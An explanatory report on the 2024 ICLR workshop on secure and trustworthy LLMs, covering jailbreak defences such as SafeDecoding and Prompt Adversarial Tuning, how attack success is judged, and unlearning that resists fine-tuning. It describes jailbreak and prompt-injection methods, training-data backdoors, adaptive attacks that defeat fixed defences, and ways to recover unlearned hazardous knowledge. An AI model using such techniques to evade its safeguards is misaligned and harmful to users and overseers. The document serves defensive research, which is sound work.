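# The Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models (SeT LLM) workshop at ICLR 2024

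## What was the SeT LLM workshop, who ran it and what did it ask for?

The Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models workshop, or SeT LLM, was a one-day research meeting on the security, privacy and reliability of large language models. It took place in Vienna on 11 May 2024, the last day of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. University researchers organized it, issued a public call for short papers and announced six invited speakers. Four of the organizers later announced a workshop with the same name, SeT-LLM, for the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026.

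A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text, hundreds of times for a long answer. The model receives the question, the developer's standing instructions and any document the user pastes in as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format forces it to treat some tokens as instructions and the rest as material to read. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of how researchers investigate LLM security, lists this difficulty in telling instructions from data among the models' weaknesses.

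Developers build these models in stages, starting with pre-training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to fit the model to a particular task. Safety training is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Pre-training is so expensive, according to *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), that most organisations probably cannot do it themselves. They fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, sometimes one that others have already fine-tuned, and may have no good way to find out where it came from or what data was used at each stage.

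### A place on the ICLR programme

ICLR mainly publishes research papers, and anyone can read the referees' reports on submissions, including rejected ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives the number of submissions as 3,407 in 2022 and 4,966 in 2023.

ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes workshops as an informal setting for discussing work in progress and future directions. ICLR hopes that a good workshop will help a subfield agree on its common problems and build a community around them. The organizers choose the subject, publicize the event, put together the programme and moderate the day. ICLR wanted workshops that would draw between 1% and 10% of the conference's attendees. The organizers of each accepted workshop could name four people for free registration.

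Organizers could apply to hold a workshop at the 2024 conference from 7 September to 27 October 2023, a week longer than first planned. The five workshop chairs received 103 proposals, more than in any earlier year, and accepted 20, the limit set by the number of rooms at the Vienna venue (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*). For the 2023 conference, 26 of 51 proposals had been accepted, five of them as fully virtual events (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*). The acceptance rate thus fell from about one in two to about one in five.

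The chairs relied first on the reviewers' rankings. They then tried to balance theory, applications and interdisciplinary work, and looked for a mix of countries, genders, institutions and career stages among the organizers and speakers. Dieng, Oala and colleagues gave more detailed guidance for the following year in *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*. They told reviewers to consider, among other things, whether the topic was likely to break new ground or repeat old debates, how much room the programme left for discussion, how good the proposed speakers were and whether the team had run events before. The reviewers for 2024 probably had similar guidance.

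SeT LLM's place among the 20 is therefore decent evidence that reviewers found the subject timely and the team credible. The selection was over before the workshop opened for submissions in January 2024, so it tells us nothing about the papers.

ICLR scheduled SeT LLM in room Schubert 5 in Vienna from 9:00 to 17:00, at nearly the same hours as three workshops on related subjects, so attendees interested in LLM safety had to choose among them. The other three covered reliable and responsible foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), privacy in machine learning, and LLM-driven agents. The privacy workshop listed "privacy for large language models" among its topics, and SeT LLM's call covered it too.

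### The organizers and their aim

The workshop's own site, SeT LLM, lists seven organizers. Three worked in California: Anima Anandkumar at the California Institute of Technology, Nanyun Peng at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Jieyu Zhao at the University of Southern California. Jinghui Chen was at Penn State University, Ting Wang at Stony Brook University, Chaowei Xiao at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Yisen Wang at Peking University. ICLR's page for the event, *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, lists the same seven and adds Yulia Tsvetkov.

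Several of the organizers also worked on the same problems elsewhere that year. Xiao and Anandkumar were among the seven people who prepared a tutorial on LLM security and privacy for a conference in Mexico City in June. *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the tutorial; this Chen is Muhao Chen, who was not a SeT LLM organizer. Zhao co-edited the *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2024)* with Ovalle, Chang and colleagues (2024). Ting Wang was listed as an invited speaker for the Large Model Safety Workshop in Singapore.

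On the workshop's site, the organizers wrote that developers build LLMs from massive amounts of text and then apply them to many different tasks, so building, deploying and operating them all raise problems of security and trust. The workshop was to identify those problems and discuss solutions, from theory through algorithms to applications. On ICLR's page, the organizers described a broader aim with more emphasis on ethics, listing bias and misinformation alongside attacks and promising to "bridge gaps between academia and industry". The announced line-up did little to bridge those gaps, because the workshop's site lists every organizer and speaker with a university affiliation.

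### The call for papers

The call listed eleven topics and welcomed others. Two of the eleven concern attacks and the defences against them. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model go wrong. With LLMs the most familiar kind is the jailbreak, which is written to get an answer that the model's safety training should have prevented. Some jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request, for example as a scene in a novel. Others come from a program that searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The 2024 call does not use the word "jailbreak", but work on the subject fitted under adversarial attacks.

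Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = answers that a judge counts as harmful ÷ attempts made

If an attacker tries 200 harmful requests and the judge counts 50 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 25%. A good defence should lower the rate while keeping the model useful for ordinary requests. The judge may be a person, another LLM or a simple program that looks for refusal phrases. These can disagree about the same answer, so a rate means little unless readers know who or what judged the answers. There are other reasons to be careful with numbers in this field. *Chasing Shadows*, a paper by 15 researchers, checked a set of LLM security papers for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. One source of trouble was the unstable behaviour of the interfaces researchers use to query models.

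A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a model earlier, during training, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might slip a few hundred examples into the training data in which an odd phrase always precedes a certain kind of answer. The model learns to give that kind of answer after the phrase but otherwise behaves normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary questions will see nothing wrong. Each step in the long chain of fine-tuning gives someone another chance to plant a backdoor that the next user inherits.

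The call also asked for work on the security of deployed LLMs and on what it called new learning paradigms, such as prompt engineering, which steers a model through the wording of its input without retraining. Prompt injection belongs here, although the call did not use that term either. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The user is the attacker in a typical jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection, for instance when an assistant reads a stranger's email and carries out an order hidden in it.

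The list also included privacy leakage, copyright protection and plagiarism. A model can reproduce passages of its training text, and those passages may contain personal details or be under copyright. One possible remedy is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities. Retraining the model without a text removes that text's influence but takes a lot of computation, so unlearning methods aim to use less. It is hard to prove that they have worked, because a model that has stopped mentioning something may still have the knowledge and reveal it under the right prompt. Such proof matters more when researchers try to use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge.

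Several topics concerned how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The organizers wanted methods for assessing and assuring reliability, for detecting and reducing toxic speech, and for verifying facts, with hallucination (fluent output that is false) as their example. Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output by what happens inside the network, was listed as a separate topic, though it can help with most of the others. For example, someone who could interpret a network's internals well might find a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

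This list is very broad for a one-day meeting, and almost any paper about a fault in an LLM could have fit it.

### From submission to final version

Authors submitted through OpenReview, the website ICLR also uses for its own peer review. The main text could be up to four pages in the conference's format, with no limit on references and appendices. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names, and authors had to remove any link that might identify them. The organizers recruited reviewers partly through an open form on the site.

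Submissions opened on 15 January 2024 and were originally due on 12 February. The organizers extended the deadline to 19 February because of the Lunar New Year and requests for more time. They could not also delay decisions, because ICLR required every workshop to notify authors by 3 March. Dieng and colleagues explain in the next year's guidance that the notification date matters to contributors who have applied to ICLR for financial help. The extension cut the time for review from 20 days to 13. ICLR's suggested submission deadline of 3 February would have allowed about four weeks.

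Accepted papers were allowed a fifth page in the final version, which was due on 12 April, nine days later than first announced. The organizers' policy was to make the papers public on OpenReview, without formal proceedings, and to keep the reviews private. This made the workshop less open than ICLR itself, where readers can see the reviews of conference papers.

Acceptance was non-archival: papers were made public but did not count as published in proceedings, so authors could still publish them elsewhere. The organizers also accepted papers under review at other venues, which left authors with little to lose by taking part. A group with a long paper under review at a major conference could submit a four-page version to the workshop in Vienna and collect comments while waiting for the conference's decision. Authors with only a preliminary result could present it and still publish the finished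 work later. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, particularly encourages this second kind of paper. It lists a test of a simple unpublished idea, a modest theoretical result and a follow-up experiment on someone else's paper as examples of suitable short papers, and says workshops should not serve mainly as a venue for work already published.

The same freedom let one paper appear at several workshops. The Stanford AI Laboratory's list of its work at ICLR 2024 places *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* under four workshops, including SeT LLM (SAIL, 2024). Low-rank adaptation reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small set of added numbers. Zhoujie Ding, Ken Ziyu Liu and their co-authors studied the fairness of this method. Fairness is not among the workshop's eleven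 topics, although the description on ICLR's page mentions bias.

Acceptance at SeT LLM is therefore a modest credential. It means that reviewers with less than two weeks found a four-page account worth discussing. The full version, if one followed, and other researchers' results with the method are stronger tests of the paper.

### The invited speakers

The site listed six speakers, with more to come. Bo Li of the University of Chicago worked on the trustworthiness of LLMs in general. *Towards Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Koyejo and Li, 2024) was a tutorial they gave in March on recent findings and open questions. SAIL lists three papers on related subjects that Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford co-authored for the main conference that same week. The first describes a way to find risks in LLM agents by having another language model imitate the tools they use, so that mistakes do no real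 damage. The second is about whether a model can learn to produce watermarked text, which has a statistical pattern that lets software recognise it as machine-made. The third presents lessons from safety training on LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available models.

The other four were Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA, Robin Jia of USC, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University and Chaowei Xiao, who was also one of the organizers. Xiao's double role would have been a problem a year later, when Dieng and colleagues barred organizers from giving talks at their own workshops and let them only introduce the day or moderate a panel. Hashimoto had a scheduling conflict, since ICLR lists him as an organizer of a workshop on data problems for foundation models, which ran in another room from 9:00 to 17:00 on the same day.

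It is uncertain whether all six spoke, because the schedule on SeT LLM's site still reads "TBD" and ICLR's programme gives the workshop's hours and room but no list of talks. An event entry in the research repository of EPFL, a Swiss university, titled *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Model*, confirms the date and the city. The workshop's papers are better documented than its talks, and include two defences against jailbreaks, SafeDecoding and Prompt Adversarial Tuning.

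## How did the jailbreak defences presented there work, and have they held up?

SafeDecoding and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) are both ways to protect an existing model. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes how a model picks the first tokens of its answer. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a short string of tokens in front of the user's message. ICLR's programme lists SafeDecoding as an oral presentation at the workshop and PAT as a poster. Yisen Wang, who co-wrote the PAT paper, was also one of the workshop's organizers. The full versions appeared at other leading conferences, SafeDecoding at ACL 2024 and PAT at NeurIPS 2024.

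### SafeDecoding

Xu and colleagues began by looking at the probabilities that models under attack assign to possible next tokens. They found that when a jailbreak works, tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", have much higher probabilities than tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "As". But the refusal tokens are still near the top of the list, so raising their probabilities at the right moment might be enough to make the model refuse.

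The push comes from a second version of the model, called the expert. To make it, the researchers collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to pick out the answers that clearly refused. They then fine-tuned the model on these refusals (at most 72) using low-rank adaptation, which took less than a minute. They avoided public datasets because fine-tuning on someone else's wording can change the expert's first tokens so much that its list no longer matches the original's.

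At each protected step, both models read the same text and rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding takes the top *k* tokens from each list, with *k* just large enough for the lists to have at least *c* tokens in common. Only those common tokens can come next. Each of them gets a new score:

new score = p(original) + α × (p(expert) − p(original))

The method then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If α is 0, the formula gives the original model's probabilities, and if α is 1, it gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which pushes the probabilities well past the expert's and exaggerates every difference between the two models.

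Here is one step with invented numbers, for a harmful request with a jailbreak attached. The value of *c* is 5, as in the paper, and the two models happen to have the same top five tokens.

| Token | Original | Expert | New score, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.04 | −1.48 |
| Here | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| Sorry | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| As | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

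The original model would almost certainly have started with "Sure". Now "I" has the highest score, so the answer will probably continue as a refusal. Negative scores aren't valid probabilities, but the paper's main tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, so they cause no problems there.

Now suppose someone asks for a soup recipe. "Sure" has a probability of 0.70 in the original model and 0.60 in the expert, while "I" has 0.05 and 0.12. The new scores are 0.40 and 0.26, so the model still starts with "Sure". If the expert were somewhat more cautious, with 0.50 for "Sure" and 0.25 for "I", the scores would be 0.10 and 0.65. The answer would then start with "I", although both models gave "Sure" a higher probability. A large α can therefore cause a refusal even when the expert is only slightly cautious.

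This is one reason SafeDecoding acts on only the first two tokens and leaves the rest of the answer to the original model. Xu and colleagues expected that using it throughout would make answers too cautious and slow. They also relied on an earlier finding that an attack usually succeeds if it can get the model to begin by agreeing.

"SafeDecoding" tested its defence on five open models with about seven billion parameters each, using six jailbreak attacks, two sets of plain harmful requests and two benchmarks of helpfulness, and compared it with six other defences. On Vicuna, a chatbot with weak safety training, the attacks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without a defence and between 0% and 9% with SafeDecoding. One attack, DeepInception, still worked at least 88% of the time against every other defence but never against SafeDecoding. Llama 2 was much harder to attack even without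 a defence, and SafeDecoding reduced the highest attack success rate on it from 32% to 4%.

The defence made the models' ordinary answers slightly worse and slower. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to varied instructions from 1 to 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating a token took 7% longer on average with Vicuna and 3% longer with Llama 2. The Vicuna version of the expert, used alone, scored 3.46 because it often refused harmless requests.

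SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, a model its developer had left uncensored. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and the other five attacks succeeded between 24% and 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this a significant improvement, which is fair for most of the attacks. But the result also points to a limit of the method, because SafeDecoding amplifies refusals that are already likely, and an uncensored model has few of them. Xu and colleagues also report that the model sometimes refused at first and then complied. They call such cases rare, although this happened in 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight.

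### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

PAT works entirely through the prompt. The developer puts the same 15 tokens in front of every user message. The tokens look like gibberish because a search program chose them for their effect on the model.

The search trains this prefix against a simulated attacker, who controls a separate string attached to harmful requests. Its basic measure is the loss, L = −log p(target answer | prompt), which is small when the model is likely to give the target answer. The attacker's string and the prefix have different goals:

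- attacker's string: minimise L(compliant answer to a harmful request)
- prefix: minimise w × L(good answer to a harmless request) + (1 − w) × L(refusal of a harmful request)

The weight w (α in the paper) sets how much ordinary usefulness counts. The program runs for 100 rounds. Each round first changes the attacker's string to make compliance more likely, then changes the prefix so that the model refuses the improved attack but still answers harmless questions. Each update tries a batch of candidate changes and keeps the best. The developer needs only the prefix afterwards.

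Mo and colleagues trained the prefix on 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, and 100 questions people had typed into Bing. They then tested it on AdvBench with five attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2. In the same test, SafeDecoding got 4.2% on Vicuna and the same 0.8% on Llama 2. The training and test requests came from the same collection, which makes the test easier than one with requests of a different kind.

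PAT also appeared to do better on ordinary tasks. Vicuna scored 6.68 on MT-Bench with PAT and 6.63 with SafeDecoding, and Llama 2 scored 6.78 and 6.07. But the SafeDecoding scores are identical to those Xu and colleagues had published, even though the two papers report different scores for the undefended models. Mo and colleagues may have copied the SafeDecoding scores instead of running the test again. If so, the comparison is unreliable, particularly for Llama 2, whose undefended score is 6.38 in one paper and 6.75 in the other.

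The methods differ more clearly in the access they need. SafeDecoding needs the model's weights to train the expert, and its token probabilities at each protected step. Training is quick, but each model needs its own expert unless someone has already made a compatible one. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), which used SafeDecoding as a comparison, describes training new experts for Qwen and Mistral models because the official code included none for those models.

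PAT needs a longer search on powerful chips, but a developer can run it once on open models and use the resulting prefix elsewhere. Mo and colleagues trained a prefix on two sizes of Vicuna and added it to prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had not released. The highest success rate among the five attacks fell from 92% to at most 5% on GPT-3.5, and from 34% to at most 2% on GPT-4. The prefix reduced ordinary performance more than it had on the open models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.6 to 60.8 for GPT-3.5 and from 78.8 to 77.3 for GPT-4.

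### What counts as a successful jailbreak

All these success rates depend on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Is Your Jailbreaking Prompt Truly Effective for Large Language Models?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues, including the workshop organizer Jinghui Chen, argued that researchers often overlook how they identify a success. They sorted existing evaluation methods into five categories, found flaws in all of them and traced the flaws to six root causes. ICLR lists the paper as another of the workshop's oral presentations.

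In SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues calculated attack success rates by checking answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were, from 1 (no harm) to 5. The two measures sometimes give very different results.

One test on Llama 2 used a rival defence that splits words into smaller tokens. The phrase-matching program counted 40% of DeepInception's attempts as successes, but GPT-4 gave the answers an average rating of only 1.16. If the ratings were whole numbers, at most 16% of the answers can have scored above the minimum of 1, so most of the supposed successes were harmless. They may have been confused or off-topic answers that didn't contain a refusal.

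The opposite happened when SafeDecoding protected Guanaco, another of the five models. The program counted only 2% of DeepInception's attempts as successes, but the average rating was 2.54, so at least 38% of the answers must have scored above 1. Answers that start with an apology and then give the harmful information would produce this pattern, and the paper's example of a refusal followed by compliance comes from Guanaco. Phrase matching is particularly unreliable for evaluating SafeDecoding, because the method makes answers start like refusals.

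PAT's averages have a different problem because they combine two scoring methods. Mo and colleagues used phrase matching for three of the five attacks. For the other two, GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. An answer rated 8 could be quite harmful and still count as a success for the defence.

Other researchers have met the same difficulty. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on how to evaluate jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a lower success rate for a well-known attack than earlier studies did, and suggests harder requests and a more conservative judge as the reasons. Even so, 20 of the 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys compared in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

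### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the tests in both papers used attackers who took no account of the defence. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it. The workshop abstract for PAT claimed success in "white-box" settings, a term that usually means the attacker knows the whole system. In the full version, Mo and colleagues claim "grey-box" robustness instead, with key parts of the defence hidden, and describe white-box robustness as an ideal that is often too demanding. To their credit, they also tested PAT against attackers who had both the model and the defence. These are the success rates on Vicuna:

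| Attack | No defence | PAT, ordinary attacker | PAT, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

On Llama 2, the adaptive attacks succeeded 9% to 15% of the time. PAT still helped, but success rates of up to 37% are far above the "nearly 0%" in the abstract. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) points out that PAT's prefix does not change after training, so an attacker who learns it has a fixed target.

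Xu and colleagues did not run such a test on SafeDecoding. They expected that people might develop attacks against it and planned to study randomising α and the number of protected tokens, which would make the defence harder to predict.

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), tests without adaptive attackers systematically overestimate how robust a defence is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives the example of two defences against prompt injection that, like PAT, change only the prompt. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and human testers got past them hundreds of times. This is only indirect evidence about PAT, which addresses a different threat with an optimized prefix. In PAT's own tests, adaptive attacks succeeded much less than 95% of the time, though a stronger attacker might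 well have succeeded more often.

### SafeDecoding on newer models

More direct evidence on SafeDecoding comes from Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026). *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* tested it and 15 other defences on Llama 3.1, a later Meta model, inside an agent with tools and memory. The tests used nine attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-5-mini judging the results and people checking its decisions. On average, the attacks succeeded 34.00% of the time without a defence and 17.56% with SafeDecoding. Eleven of the other defences had lower averages, but two of those refused every harmless request in a separate test.

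SafeDecoding was much less effective here than in the original paper. DeepInception, which had never worked against it on Vicuna, succeeded 44% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence (42%). A simple reminder to behave responsibly, which Xu and colleagues had found far weaker than SafeDecoding on Vicuna, brought the average attack success rate down to 6.44%. The reason for the difference is unclear because the model, the attacks and the judge had all changed. The change of judge probably explains part of it, since an LLM that reads the whole answer can detect when a model apologises and then complies.

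The effect on ordinary use depended heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding left usefulness almost unchanged and reduced the share of harmless requests refused in whole or in part from 8.0% to 6.4%. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that normally reasons before it answers, that share rose from 2.4% to 15.6%, and the usefulness score fell from 76% to 57%. The average number of reasoning tokens dropped from about 1,020 to 11. SafeDecoding probably made the model skip most of its reasoning, either by imposing the first two tokens or by using an expert trained on short refusals. *SafeInt* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, reported that SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score of Vicuna, an older model, by 7%, compared with 1% in the original paper.

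*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews several comparisons of attacks and defences and reports that they consistently found no single best defence.

Agents also make it harder to define a successful defence. When Mia and colleagues attacked an agent's planning, a defence in which the model checks itself reduced harmful final answers to 0%, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. They did not test SafeDecoding or PAT in that experiment. The papers on those two defences measured safety by the text of the model's answer, which does not capture harm an agent may do before answering.

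## What did the other accepted papers find about unlearning, backdoors and reliability?

SafeDecoding and PAT protect a model only while its developer runs it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the altered decoding or the protective prefix. They can also fine-tune it, and a few steps of training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers can undo its refusals. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies. *Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs*, a workshop poster by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, addresses this problem. Bo Li, one of the announced speakers, was among the paper's five authors.

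### Unlearning that is meant to survive fine-tuning

The researchers argued in their poster that safety training steers a model's answers but is superficial, so fine-tuning can undo it entirely. They said unlearning should go deeper and corrupt the model's internal representation of a dangerous subject. They tested this on MMLU, where guessing scores 25% because each question has four possible answers. Accuracy fell to that level on questions about the subjects they wanted to remove (the forget set) and held steady on other questions (the retain set). According to the abstract, white-box fine-tuning could not restore the lost performance.

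The strength of that last claim depends on how hard someone tried to retrain the model. In August 2024 the same five authors and ten others released a much larger study, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), with a later method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with enough computing power to repeat a large part of the original pre-training could build an unprotected model anyway.

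Ordinary unlearning looks for weights with which the model does badly on the forbidden subject. TAR looks for weights with which it will still do badly after an attacker has fine-tuned it, and it does this by simulating attacks during training:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model. It does not have to resist fine-tuning yet.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
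3. Measure how much the attacked copy has recovered, and compute a change of weights that would reduce the recovery.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with another that preserves its performance on harmless text.
5. Return to step 2 with new attacks, for 750 rounds in all.

The quantity that training tries to make small is

total loss = λ × (average recovery loss after an attack) + (retain loss before any attack)

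The retain loss is the usual loss for predicting harmless text, plus a penalty for changes in the model's internal activations on that text. The weight λ was 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security.

In step 4, TAR takes a shortcut by applying the correction computed for the attacked copy, unchanged, to the original model. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight influences all 64 steps of the attack. The shortcut comes from meta-learning, a family of methods usually used to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR uses these methods to find starting weights from which one subject is hard to learn.

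The choice of recovery loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option of making the correct next token in forbidden text as unlikely as possible, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for high entropy, which means spreading its probability evenly over many tokens, as a model would if it couldn't predict the next one. With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the 64 steps.

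They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. They attacked each model in 26 ways for biosecurity and 24 for the other two subjects, varying the data, the learning rate (the size of each training step), the optimizer and other settings. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that alters the model's representations of the forbidden subject.

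| Subject | WMDP, no unlearning | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR also reduced general knowledge, measured on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a product, since it is about a quarter of the original model's margin over guessing.

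The averages also overstate the defence's strength, because an attacker needs only one method that works. If four of the 26 biosecurity attacks had restored everything and the other 22 nothing, the average would have been about 35%, almost exactly the figure in the table. Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They thought later work could easily fix these weaknesses. Some of the 26 attacks were included because they had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the final version already included some fixes of this kind.

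TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3, while the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. Perhaps refusals are harder to protect because a model has to be able to do what people ask to be useful, whereas it can still be useful without knowing a subject such as virology.

### Does unlearned knowledge stay removed?

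Researchers now call this kind of test a relearning attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes it as restoring unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on even a small part of the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) presents another unlearning method and uses fine-tuning in its tests as the simplest and most reliable way to make removed behaviour reappear.

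If an unlearned model answers virology questions well after someone fine-tunes it on virology, it may have kept the knowledge or may have just learned it again. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers divided facts into two groups so that learning one group would not help a model guess the other. For example, one dataset pairs major events with their years, and knowing the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. Correct answers in that test must come from knowledge that was still in the weights, and no technique they tried had removed a significant fraction of it.

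Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same weakness in an idealized case. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information, which is about the best target unlearning could have. A few steps of fine-tuning still reversed the effect, so training can drastically change a model's answers while leaving its underlying abilities intact. Their remedy was to train a new, randomly initialized network on the unlearned model's outputs. The new network picks up the behaviour without the hidden abilities. In tests on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. However, the appeal of unlearning was that it would avoid most of the computation needed for retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for acting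 earlier, by filtering the pre-training data of open-weight models.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues changed the unlearning process itself. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes. The forgetting should therefore survive small changes in any direction, including those made by an attacker's fine-tuning. The method consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, and also helped against jailbreaks. It takes less computation than TAR because it does not need to simulate a full attack in every round. However, resistance to small changes does not protect against an attacker who changes the weights a lot.

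This may partly explain the bleak result in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). The paper fully fine-tuned several well-known unlearned models on biology material from WMDP, leaving out the test questions. Only some of the unlearning methods had claimed to resist relearning. A few slowed the attack, but only at small learning rates, and none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough rates. Learning rates were also one of TAR's weak points.

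An unlearned model may resist relearning only because unlearning damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour, leaving them unable to relearn much of anything. TAR's scores of 55% to 61% on general knowledge rule out such a collapse, though the damage TAR did may account for some of its resistance. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* avoids rewarding such damage by rejecting any trial in which the loss on retained text rises more than 0.05 above its starting value.

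Attackers can often recover unlearned knowledge without fine-tuning. Yuan (2025) used optimized strings of tokens, much like those in automated jailbreaks, to recover it for 55.2% of questions without access to the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that removing certain directions from an unlearned model's internal activations raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The survey also reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. The survey's source for both results concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it.

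Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that ordinary questions can reveal failures of unlearning. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 they reviewed, 82% used separate forget and retain sets, as the workshop poster did. They then made harmless changes to popular benchmarks, writing only coherent English questions on the benchmark's subject. Some changes exposed information the model had supposedly lost. Others, which linked forgotten and retained material in one query, made the model fail on things it should still have known. A benchmark that always tests the two kinds of material separately will miss both faults.

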